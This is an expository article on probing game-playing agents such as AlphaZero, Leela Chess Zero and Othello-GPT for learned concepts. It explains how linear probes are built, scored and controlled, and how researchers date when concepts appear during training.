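# Probing game-playing agents for concepts learned in training

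## Agents, activations and what it means to have a concept

Probing is a way of finding out what a neural network has learned. A game-playing network computes thousands of numbers, called activations, to turn a position into a move. Researchers record the activations for many positions and train a much smaller model, the probe, to predict some property of the game from them. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations encode that property in a form that is easy to extract. Since at least 2018, researchers have applied the method to agents that play Capture the Flag, chess, Hex and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, partly to learn when in training a given concept appears.

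AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a simple example. Its network's input contains the positions of the pieces now and over the previous seven half-moves, along with the side to move, the castling rights and a few counters. The input does not mark whether a queen is under attack, and training did not reward the network for keeping track of this. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) wrote a function that returns "true" when one side can capture the other's queen, used it to label positions from human games, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the network's activations. The probe was highly accurate on positions it had not been trained on.

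The claim that the network has the concept of a threatened queen can mean several things, and a successful probe establishes only the weakest of them. Understanding why requires knowing roughly how such agents work.

### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its environment returns a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters of the agent's network so that actions which led to more reward become more probable. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) state the goal as finding a policy, a rule giving each action a probability, which maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ sets how much later rewards count. In chess, the agent receives a reward only when the game ends (−1 for a loss, 0 for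 a draw, +1 for a win), and nobody labels good moves or concepts for it along the way.

In self-play, an agent trains against itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does. Jaderberg and colleagues considered plain self-play potentially unstable and hard to run in parallel, so for Capture the Flag they trained a population of 30 agents that played with and against one another.

AlphaZero's network takes a position s and returns (p, v) = f(s). The policy p gives a probability for every move, and the value v estimates the result of the game. Each layer between input and output transforms the activations of the layer before it. McGrath and colleagues studied a network with 20 of these layers, each producing 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, or 256 for every square of the board.

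AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out continuations before each move (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Each simulation starts from the current position and steps down a tree of possible replies, favouring moves that have few visits so far, a high probability under p and a high average value in earlier simulations. After a fixed number of simulations (800 per move in the training runs that McGrath and colleagues examined), the program turns the visit counts into a new distribution over moves, π, and picks its move from that.

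Training then pulls the network towards what the search found. For each position the procedure reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game, θ stands for the network's parameters and c sets the strength of a penalty on large parameters. The first term improves the value estimate. The second is smallest when p equals π, so it makes the network imitate the search. Suppose the network gives the capture of a queen a probability of 5%, and the search, having tried the capture and found that it wins, spends 600 of its 800 simulations on it. Then π for that move is 75%, and training pushes the network's 5% up towards that figure. In the next round the search starts from the improved guess.

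"AlphaZero" refers to two players: the bare network, which plays its most probable move, and the network with search. The difference matters a good deal for probing because search can find by trial what the network has not yet learned. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested the two separately in Hex, where each player tries to build an unbroken chain of pieces across the board.

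Training starts from random parameters, and the software saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals. McGrath and colleagues saved one every 1,000 steps over a run of a million steps; Lovering and colleagues worked with 21 checkpoints of their main Hex agent. Each checkpoint is a complete network, so a researcher can feed the same positions to all of them and repeat the same probing procedure. Any change in the probe's accuracy must then come from a change in the network. The result holds only for that network. The training method carries over between games, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out.

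A chess position shows nearly everything a player needs, but an agent playing Capture the Flag receives only the pixels of a first-person view, which don't show a flag that has left the screen. Recurrent networks deal with this by carrying an internal state between steps, so the state at time t depends on the new image and the state at time t − 1. The agents of Jaderberg and colleagues combine a fast-changing state with a slow-changing one and add an external memory. A probe on such an agent reads the carried state, which can hold information missing from the current image.

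### Concepts as functions

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that assigns a number to each input, c: ℝᵈ → ℝ, where d is the size of the input. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take whole-number values, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous values, such as a score for how freely the pieces can move. The Capture the Flag study used 200 yes-or-no features, among them "Did I see my teammate recently?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" The answers to questions like these depend on the past or future course of the game, and the game engine supplies them.

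Under this definition, a concept is a function that the researcher defines, and it exists whether or not any network represents it. A network may instead represent something that is merely correlated with the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe cannot distinguish between the two.

Whether a queen can be captured follows from where the pieces stand, so the information is already in the network's input. The layers cannot add to that information, by a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality, but they can put it into a more accessible form. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several disciplines speak of representation, illustrates this with the eye. The signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that no simple readout can extract. This is why most probes are linear.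 A sufficiently powerful probe could work out the queen threat from the raw board, so its success would reflect its own computation and tell us very little about AlphaZero.

### Decodable, used, displayed

A concept is decodable if a probe can predict it in new situations more accurately than suitable baselines. It is used if altering its trace in the activations changes the agent's moves, or the probabilities from which the agent picks them. A skill is displayed if it can be seen in the agent's play.

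Baker and colleagues mention a rat that searches a maze for food while its brain registers the texture of the walls. A tiny network with two activations, T and F, can stand in for the rat. T is 0 for smooth walls and 1 for rough ones, and F is 0 when the food is on the right and 1 when it is on the left. The network computes a score of 0 for turning right and F − 2 for turning left, converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total, and takes the more probable turn.

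Wall texture is perfectly decodable here, since a probe need only read T, but the agent does not use it. T enters neither score, so changing it has no effect. The location of the food is both decodable and used, because changing F from 0 to 1 raises the probability of turning left from 12% to 27%. Yet the agent turns right every time and misses the food whenever it lies to the left, so it does not display the skill of going to the food. The scores come from a counterexample that Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) devised for language models in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They used it to make the further point that a wrong answer does not prove a loss of information, since the score for "left" still reveals where the food is.

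An agent can also show a skill without having a matching concept to decode from its activations. If the rat had a search procedure that simulated both arms of the maze and reported where the food was, it would turn toward the food even with T and F deleted. Similarly, AlphaZero should be able to find a checkmate in one move at the very start of training. Its network is random, but its 800 simulations will almost surely include the mating move, which counts as a win under the rules of chess.

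Trained networks also show some of these separations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never uses. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that information about future moves can be decoded from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine trained like AlphaZero, and that the network uses this information. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025) found positions in which the same network computes the winning line and is influenced by it, but ranks another move higher.

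Use is the hardest of the three claims to establish. Ideally, researchers would switch the concept off and leave everything else unchanged, but the rules of a game seldom allow this. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen, meaning one that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so one concept cannot change without the other. Researchers can instead alter the activations directly. This tests whether the network uses what the probe reads, but it may also produce activations unlike any in real play, and the network may then make incoherent moves for reasons unrelated to the concept.

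Some writers would reserve the word "representation" for cases that pass a stricter test. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that the activations correlate with the property, that the model use them for its task, and that they can get the property wrong. Baker and colleagues accept different uses of the word in different research projects. When estimating when an agent learned a skill, it seems safer to avoid the word and say which of the three claims the evidence supports, because during training, too, some of them can hold without the others.

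Ravulapalli and Chadha provide an example from outside games. They gave checkpoints of Pythia, a family of public language models, prompts that pair six names with six tasks, add distracting words and then ask for the task that belongs to one name. Between training steps 1,000 and 143,000, a mid-sized model's wrong answers fell only from 330 to 272 out of 400. Among those wrong answers, the share on which a probe identified the correct task rose from 23% to 83%, compared with 17% for random guessing. The researchers chose the probed layer separately at each checkpoint, so the two percentages may come from different layers. Even so, the correct task became much easier to decode while the model's answers improved only modestly. The model still answered most trials wrongly at the end of training, so the probe's improvement was not a sign that it would soon be able to do the task reliably.

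### Why look inside

Probing is useful because play does not reveal everything about an agent. Lovering and colleagues recall that AlphaZero, though exceptionally strong at Go, seemed unable to work out the consequences of a ladder, a long forced chase across the board that human beginners learn to read early. This weakness did not show in its winning record, because the record averages over the situations that arose, and an agent can win many games without meeting the ones that would expose the weakness.

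A behavioural test narrows the problem by creating a situation in which the agent can succeed only by using the skill in question. It still reveals only the skills that the agent has occasion to use. A Capture the Flag agent whose teammate never picks up the flag cannot show how well it escorts a flag carrier. A pass is also ambiguous. Lovering and colleagues treat success on their Hex tests as necessary but insufficient evidence of a concept, and they acknowledge that all the tests can be described more simply as interrupting a chain that is about to win.

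Activations are available at every position, including those where the best move has nothing to do with the concept. A probe can detect a threat to the queen even when the agent is moving a pawn on the other side of the board. However, someone has to think of the concept first and write the function that labels it.

### Three meanings of "before"

The most interesting possibility in probing is that a probe might detect a skill before it shows in the agent's play. Studies of game-playing agents report probe readings that come "before" behaviour in three senses, but only one of these is early detection of a skill.

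A reading may come from an earlier layer. Sandmann and colleagues converted the activations at each of Leela's 15 layers into move probabilities and found puzzles where the solution is the most probable move partway through the network but not at the last layer. These changes occur while the trained network evaluates a single position once.

The reading may also come earlier in the same game, before the moves it predicts. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a Sokoban agent whose recurrent state contains a plan of its upcoming steps. Such a reading predicts what the agent is about to do but not what it will later learn to do, since an agent that plans already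 has the skill.

To tell whether a probe detects a concept early in training, one has to compare checkpoints. Let t₁ be the first checkpoint at which the concept is decodable and t₂ the first at which the skill is displayed. The reading is early if t₁ comes before t₂, but both depend on choices. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that no particular level of accuracy marks a concept as present, so t₁ depends on the threshold chosen, and neither t₁ nor t₂ can be more precise than the spacing of the checkpoints. With AlphaZero, t₂ also depends on whether one tests the network alone or the network with search. Suppose that a threat to the queen becomes decodable at step 30,000, that the network alone begins to respond to it at step 40,000, and that the network with search has been responding since step 10,000. The probe is then 10,000 steps early for the network alone and 20,000 steps late for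 the network with search, which is the version that plays the games.

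## How a concept probe is built, scored and checked

The first checkpoint at which a concept counts as decodable depends on how researchers build the probe, how they score it and what they compare the score with. A probe that reaches 88% accuracy on a trained network might do as well on the raw board position or on an untrained network, so the score alone doesn't show that training has organised the network's activations around the concept.

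### From a concept to a fitted probe

A probe needs thousands of labelled situations, which would take too long to label by hand, so researchers start with a function that computes the concept. McGrath and colleagues took some of their chess functions from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote the others themselves. They applied the functions to positions from 100,000 human games. After removing duplicates, they sampled 100,000 positions to train the probe for each numerical concept, 30,000 to tune it and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the samples so that half the positions had the concept.

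Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 artificial Hex boards for each concept. They placed the concept's pattern on an empty board and added enemy pieces at random. For the boards without the concept, they kept the piece statistics the same but moved the pattern's own pieces to random cells.

The test situations must be new to the probe. Two chess positions one move apart are nearly identical, so a probe that has trained on one may get the other right from memory. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026), a study of small artificial control tasks, avoids this by putting each episode entirely in either the training set or the test set. McGrath and colleagues sampled individual positions, but they took 160,000 positions from 100,000 games, fewer than two per game on average, so any leak from training to test should be slight.

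Researchers then choose a layer and a checkpoint, run every labelled position through the frozen network and record the activations. In AlphaZero that gives a vector z of 16,384 numbers for each position. The probe predicts the concept as a weighted sum, w·z + b. To find the weights w and the constant b, McGrath and colleagues minimised

(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

where N is the number of training positions, cₙ is the true value of the concept in position n and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For yes-or-no concepts they passed the weighted sum through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.

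The terms with λ are an L1 penalty, which grows by the same amount for each unit of weight, however small the weight already is. A weight therefore ends up at exactly zero unless it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. The resulting probe is sparse, meaning that it uses only a fraction of the activations. Without a constraint like this, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit chance patterns in its training set. McGrath and colleagues chose λ for each probe based on its performance on the tuning positions, then repeated the procedure for every concept, layer and checkpoint.

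### Scores

For a numerical concept the usual score is the coefficient of determination,

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value of the concept over the test positions. A perfect probe scores 1 and a probe that always answers with the average scores 0. Because the errors are squared, a few badly predicted extreme positions can pull r² down a long way.

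For a yes-or-no concept with balanced samples, accuracy is suitable once it has been corrected for guessing. McGrath and colleagues used s = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect probe. (The formula printed in their paper adds up the correct answers without dividing by the number of test positions. The division is needed for s to have the range they describe.)

Accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If only 5% of positions contain a concept, a probe that always outputs "no" is 95% accurate. Allchin corrects for this with (accuracy − m)/(1 − m), where m is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. When m is one half, this score equals s.

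The area under the curve (AUC) is another remedy. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen position with the concept higher than a randomly chosen position without it, so chance is 0.5 whatever the balance of the labels. It suits comparisons between layers or checkpoints because it does not require a cut-off between "yes" and "no". However, it can still make a probe for a rare concept look better than it is. If 1% of positions have the concept, and the best cut-off catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest, the AUC will be high, but only about 8% of the flagged positions will have the concept.

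F1 penalises a probe for missing a rare concept. It combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the probe flags) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used F1 when probing a network trained on the board game Othello for discs that had just been turned over, because the two classes were unbalanced. Macro F1 averages the F1 of every class with equal weight, so it suits a concept with several values when the rare ones matter as much as the common ones. A probe that always predicts "no" for a concept present in 5% of cases has a macro F1 of 0.49.

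Any of these scores is biased slightly upward if researchers use the test positions to pick the best of many layers and report only that layer. Lovering and colleagues, for instance, report each concept at the layer with the highest test accuracy.

### Controls

A probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of language models, makes this point in its summary of Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

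The most basic control is a probe fitted to the network's raw input. If a weighted sum of the input is enough to compute a concept, finding that concept inside the network doesn't show that the network learned it. McGrath and colleagues found that a simple count of each side's pieces could be computed this way.

A probe on a trained network should beat both a probe on the raw input and a probe on an untrained network of the same design with random parameters. The second comparison is needed because a layer can contain more numbers than the input. AlphaZero's input has 7,616 numbers and each of its layers has 16,384, so a probe on a layer can score higher even if the network computes nothing useful. A study of checkpoints can use the one saved before training as the untrained network. If the agent started out as another model, that model is the baseline. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*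 (2026) examined language models before and after reinforcement learning on a board game. A probe for how far the game had progressed reached an AUC of 1.000 both times, so training on the game cannot explain its success.

Random targets can reveal a different kind of error, such as a leak between training and test data or a mistake in the code. McGrath and colleagues assigned each position a random number and trained probes to predict it. Random numbers can't be predicted, so the score on held-out positions should be close to zero, and a higher score points to one of these errors. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* shuffled the true labels and obtained an average AUC of 0.50 with a maximum of 0.61. The paper presents this as evidence that its probes are not too powerful, but a held-out score on shuffled labels should stay near chance however powerful the probe is. The result seems better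 evidence of how high a score can get by luck.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the power of probes trained to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict random labels. Each word in the vocabulary was given one of 45 labels at random and kept it wherever the word occurred. Most words in the test sentences had also occurred in training, so a probe could succeed by memorising each word's label, but the model's knowledge of grammar did not help. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

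A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Accuracy on the real task doesn't distinguish the two probes, but the larger one could have learned nearly any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

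Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify. Similarly, a probe may improve between checkpoints because training has made situations easier to memorise, without making the concept any clearer.

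Once duplicates are removed, board positions do not recur as words do, so a control cannot give each recurring item a fixed random label. Lovering and colleagues instead rearranged the cells at random, using the same rearrangement for every board. They fed the scrambled boards to the network and trained a second set of probes to predict the original labels. A scrambled board holds the same information as the original, because the scrambling can be reversed, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex. If the probes do nearly as well on scrambled boards, their success does not depend on what the network has learned about the game.

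In an invented example, a probe for a Hex pattern is 88% accurate on a middle layer. The control accuracies are 70% on the raw input and 58% on the same layer when the network receives scrambled boards. With balanced labels, the values of s are 0.76, 0.40 and 0.16. The selectivity is 88 − 58 = 30 percentage points, and the gain over the raw input is 18 points. With 1,000 test boards, the standard error of that gain is about 2 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

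The 18 points are the safer measure of what the network contributes. A linear probe applied directly to the scrambled boards would also score 70%, because scrambling moves every cell to a fixed new place and the probe's weights can be moved to match. The fall from 70% to 58% must therefore come from the network, whose layers make the scrambled boards harder to read. So 12 of the 30 points of selectivity come from lost accuracy on meaningless boards, and 18 come from improved accuracy on real ones. If an untrained network of the same width reached 86%, most of that improvement could not be credited to training.

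### Information and ease of reading

A gain over the raw input is a gain in ease of reading, since the data processing inequality rules out any gain in information. To state the inequality exactly, write T for the concept, S for the input and R for the activations at some layer. The mutual information I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T, where H is the uncertainty in bits. Since the network computes R from S alone, the inequality gives

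I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

A yes-or-no concept that is true in half of the chess positions carries 1 bit of uncertainty. The position contains the information needed to resolve it, and a layer can preserve all of that information or lose part of it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, concluded from this that if the purpose of probing is to estimate I(T; R), researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. Any probe's average prediction loss, measured in bits, is at least H(T | R). A loss of 0.4 bits on a 1-bit concept therefore means that the activations carry at least 0.6 bits about the concept, and a better probe can only tighten that bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds the concept and one that learns the task. They also showed that if no two sentences produce the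 same activations, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence as the sentence itself does.

The argument is sound, but it makes the question uninteresting for chess, since a probe that applied the rules itself would score 100% on every layer that still determines the position, trained or not. Researchers want to know how easily a probe with limited power can recover the concept, which *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) calls the "easiness to decode". A linear probe's score measures this for one very limited kind of probe.

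Pimentel and colleagues call for a more formal definition of ease of extraction. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) defines it by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, and more complicated probes take more bits to describe. McGrath and colleagues mention this method as a possible improvement on theirs.

For an agent with a memory, the input in the inequality is everything the agent has observed so far. A probe that predicts a concept better than the current image alone allows may therefore have found something the agent remembered. No probe can recover information the agent has forgotten.

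### Success for the wrong reason

A probe can succeed by detecting only a correlate of the concept. For example, passed pawns (those that no enemy pawn can stop) are more common late in the game, when few pieces are left, so a probe for them that responded only to the number of pieces would beat chance. Testing on new positions doesn't reveal this if the same correlation holds there.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predicted which intermediate states of a reasoning process would lead to a correct answer if inserted into another run. Early states did so more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state was. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same point in the process. The real probes' AUC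 was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they were detecting more than a state's place in the process. A chess study could shuffle labels among positions with the same move number. For agents with a memory, whose labels change slowly from step to step, a suitable control is the one in *Refit the Probe* (2026), which swaps whole sequences of labels between episodes and so preserves how the labels change over time.

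Scrambled boards do not remove every confound. In the Hex data, the pieces of a pattern are close together on boards with the concept and scattered on boards without it. A probe might therefore succeed on a network that registered only clusters of friendly pieces. Scrambling would destroy the clusters along with the pattern, so selectivity would stay high. For such cases, *Excess Separability* requires a further control, the strongest classifier that researchers can build from superficial differences between the two sets of boards.

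Wide layers are another source of false positives. A classical theorem on random features shows that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of an input from a large enough collection of random non-linear functions of that input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulation that used two hidden numbers to generate 256 inputs and passed them through a small network with random parameters. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. AlphaZero's layers are about 160 times wider than that. However, a threat to a queen can vanish when one piece moves one square, so it is much less smooth than the properties the theorem covers.

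In practice, training still makes a difference. Kutluozen and colleagues probed a large vision model for the positions of objects in drawn scenes. With the same fixed penalty for both probes, r² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained copy, but this penalty weighed more heavily on the untrained model's features. With a tuned penalty, the untrained copy reached 0.66. A study that tunes its probes for the trained network and reuses those settings on the untrained one can therefore exaggerate the effect of training.

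Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests. Reverse prediction measures the share of the variance in the activations that can be predicted from the hidden properties. Spectral concentration measures the extent to which the directions in which the activations vary most are linear functions of those properties. Transfer measures how well a probe fitted under one set of conditions scores under another. In the simulation, two trained networks both had perfect ordinary probe scores, but their reverse prediction scores were 0.99 and 0.78. The vision model's reverse prediction score was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the untrained copy.

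A low reverse score would be weak evidence that a chess network lacks a concept, because the network has to track many things at once and any one of them may account for little of the variation. Kutluozen and colleagues say that low scores rule out only a representation dominated by the chosen properties. Testing transfer looks more useful for games. If a probe fitted to positions from human play has found the concept itself, it should still work on composed problems or on the agent's own games.

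### Concepts that a probe misses

A failed probe is weak evidence that the concept is absent, because the sparsity penalty can cause the failure. McGrath and colleagues imagine a set of 64 activations, one per square, in which the activation for the queen's square is positive when the queen can be captured. These activations contain all the information the probe needs, but a sparse probe may keep only the weights for squares where queens are often in danger and miss threats elsewhere. They suspect that the penalty also explains why many pawn concepts scored poorly, since a board has more pawns than any other kind of piece.

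The network may also encode a concept in a form that no weighted sum can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a case from language research in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones. Kutluozen and colleagues point to superposition, where a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so their directions overlap. A linear probe can fail there even though each feature has its own direction. One check is to repeat the analysis with a small non-linear probe. When *Refit the Probe* did this, the scores hardly improved where the linear probe already did well (0.969 against 0.961 in one case) and generally fell where it did badly, which suggests that the low scores were not caused by using a linear probe.

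Othello-GPT shows how the choice of labels can produce the same failure. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this network, built like a small language model, on lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello to predict a legal next move. Its input included neither the board nor the rules, but only 0.01% of its top choices were illegal.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer cut the error to 1.7%. On the untrained network, these larger probes were still wrong about 25% of the time, so they were not simply computing the board state themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a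 simple linear form.

Nanda and colleagues probed the same network with different labels. Instead of "black" or "white", they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Linear probes were then up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% with the old labels.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when the product m × p is +1. A linear probe given m and p separately cannot compute the colour, because it must give m a single weight, and that weight would have to be positive on Black's turns and negative on White's. The probe can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of squares were empty in the data of Li and colleagues, so a probe that recognised these and guessed each disc's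 colour at random would score 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%, close to what the linear probes achieved.

Both teams also changed the activations directly and found that the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the network also uses the information. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the experiment to seven language models and reports accuracies of up to 99% with an unsupervised method. In chess, AlphaZero receives the board from the perspective of the player to move, so a concept defined in terms of White and Black could look absent for the same reason.

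### Tasks with a known hidden state

In chess, nobody can list everything a good player must keep track of, so it is hard to tell whether an agent plays badly because it lacks a concept. Allchin built tasks in which the relevant state is known exactly. Each is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them as it reads symbols. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent has a one-half chance of getting to choose the symbol. Otherwise, the environment draws it at random. The agent sees the symbols but not the state, and receives a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state.

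Since the rules are known, one can calculate the best achievable success rate by working backwards from the end:

V(q, r) = ½ maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + ½ Eₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

where q is the current state, r is the number of steps left, δ(q, a) is the state that follows symbol a and Eₐ is the average over random symbols. Allchin scored each agent's success against this optimum and, separately, trained a linear probe to read the true state from its recurrent network. He also trained the same kind of network directly on the correct states, and it learned to track them. A failed probe on an agent therefore meant that reinforcement learning had not produced a readable state, although the network could have held one.

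In 106 of 153 randomly generated automata, the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. Such failures were much more common in permutation automata, where no symbol merges two states (86 of 103, against 20 of 50 for the rest). Parity is an example, since an early 1 affects every later state. Allchin suggests that the agent gets too little feedback on its early actions in such tasks. In parity, a single later random symbol makes even and odd equally likely at the end, so an early choice influences the result only if the agent controls every step after it. If the agent controls half the steps, the bound on the learning signal halves with each further step, falling to about a thousandth of its original size after ten. Allchin offers this only as a possible explanation, and the calculation assumes that later actions do not depend on what came before, which may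 not be true of a trained agent.

The experiment also tests whether a probe's result depends on who plays the games that supply its data. An agent may reach only a small part of the possible situations, and a probe trained on its play then has to distinguish only those. When Allchin used random play instead, 10 of the 47 automata that had passed the test failed it, and 4 of the 106 that had failed passed. Some of these may have crossed the threshold by chance, but the agents' own play apparently inflated the scores of a fair number of probes. The risk is greater when researchers compare checkpoints, because an agent's play changes as it trains. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same human games throughout, but that meant testing AlphaZero on positions it might seldom reach itself.

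In 21 of the 153 automata, the probe recovered the state but the agent achieved less than 85% of the best possible success rate. The reverse was rarer, with only two of the 106 agents without a readable state exceeding that threshold. If a concept becomes readable before the agent can play well, probes partway through training would find the same pattern as in the 21. But Allchin probed these agents only at the end, so nobody knows whether they would have played well with more training. He also followed two tasks through a longer run with a weaker training method. The agent's success and the probe's accuracy rose together on a task involving remainders after division by three, but neither changed on parity.

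## Chess concepts in AlphaZero across training

McGrath and colleagues followed 209 chess concepts through training, compared with Allchin's two small tasks. They tracked the concepts at every layer of AlphaZero's network over a million training steps, and compared when the concepts appeared with when the network's outputs and play changed. McGrath's team published the results as a preprint in 2021 and as a journal article in 2022, and a few of the dates differ between the two.

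Of these concepts, 93 come from Stockfish 8. Its evaluation function scores a position by adding up terms such as material (the worth of the pieces), mobility (how many squares they attack), king safety, threats and space. The sum, called the total score, estimates who stands better before the engine searches any moves. Stockfish computes most terms separately for each side and for the middle game and endgame. McGrath and colleagues concentrated on the difference between the sides, weighted by the stage of the game. They wrote the other 116 concepts themselves, including checks, pins, forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and features of the pawn structure. They chose an old version of Stockfish because many observations of how it differs from AlphaZero had already been published. Sandmann and colleagues later used the same terms on Leela, partly to keep their measurements comparable.

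Some of these concepts, such as whether a king is in check, are determined by the board and the rules, while others include a judgement. Stockfish's term for threats, for example, both detects threats and assigns each one a value. A probe may therefore score poorly on it because AlphaZero values threats differently, even if the network represents every threat.

### Reading a what-when-where plot

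McGrath and colleagues plotted the probe scores for each concept as a surface over layer and training step, which they called a what-when-where plot. Following one layer through training shows when the concept became easier to read there. Comparing layers at one checkpoint shows where the network makes the concept readable while it evaluates a single position.

McGrath and colleagues point out in the journal article that two edges of the surface are controls: layer 0, the raw input, and step 0, the untrained network. Only a surface that is low along both edges and high elsewhere shows that training has made the concept easier to decode.

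The r² for Stockfish's total score is very low early in training and begins to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps it exceeds 0.75 from layer 10 onwards, and at about 128,000 steps it levels off.

### When concepts become decodable

Scores for many other concepts also stay low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps, then rise quickly. In a trained network, they also rise with depth, typically up to layer 10, and change little after that. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either select a move or compute things not on their list of concepts.

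The dates are approximate. Those for individual concepts fall on doublings (16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps), so a rise dated to 32,000 could have begun well before then. The levelling off at 128,000 may be partly due to slower learning, since the training procedure cut the size of its parameter updates to a tenth after 100,000 steps.

The probe's average accuracy for threats rises with depth because each of AlphaZero's convolutional filters combines information only from a square and its immediate neighbours. Information about a bishop therefore takes several layers to reach a distant square. An early layer can represent an attack on a queen from nearby but not from across the board. In later layers, the probe can detect more of the long-range attacks.

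Probe accuracy keeps rising throughout the network for one concept, whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. Since deciding this involves trying out the opponent's moves, McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead rather than leaving all lookahead to the search. They suggest that training produced this ability indirectly, by making the policy imitate the results of search.

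### Concepts that fade or never appear

In well-trained networks, the probe scores for some of Stockfish's terms peak at an early layer and then fall steeply. This happens with threats, material and imbalance (which rewards favourable combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops). Later layers may discard the information once they have used it, or they may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

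After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score becomes harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. This fading affects any attempt to date when a concept was learned, because a researcher who probed only the last layer might think that the network had learned about material and then forgotten it. A likelier explanation is that AlphaZero came to value pieces differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's material score includes adjustments for the position as well as a count of the pieces, and earlier observers of AlphaZero's games had noticed that it treats material imbalances in its own way.

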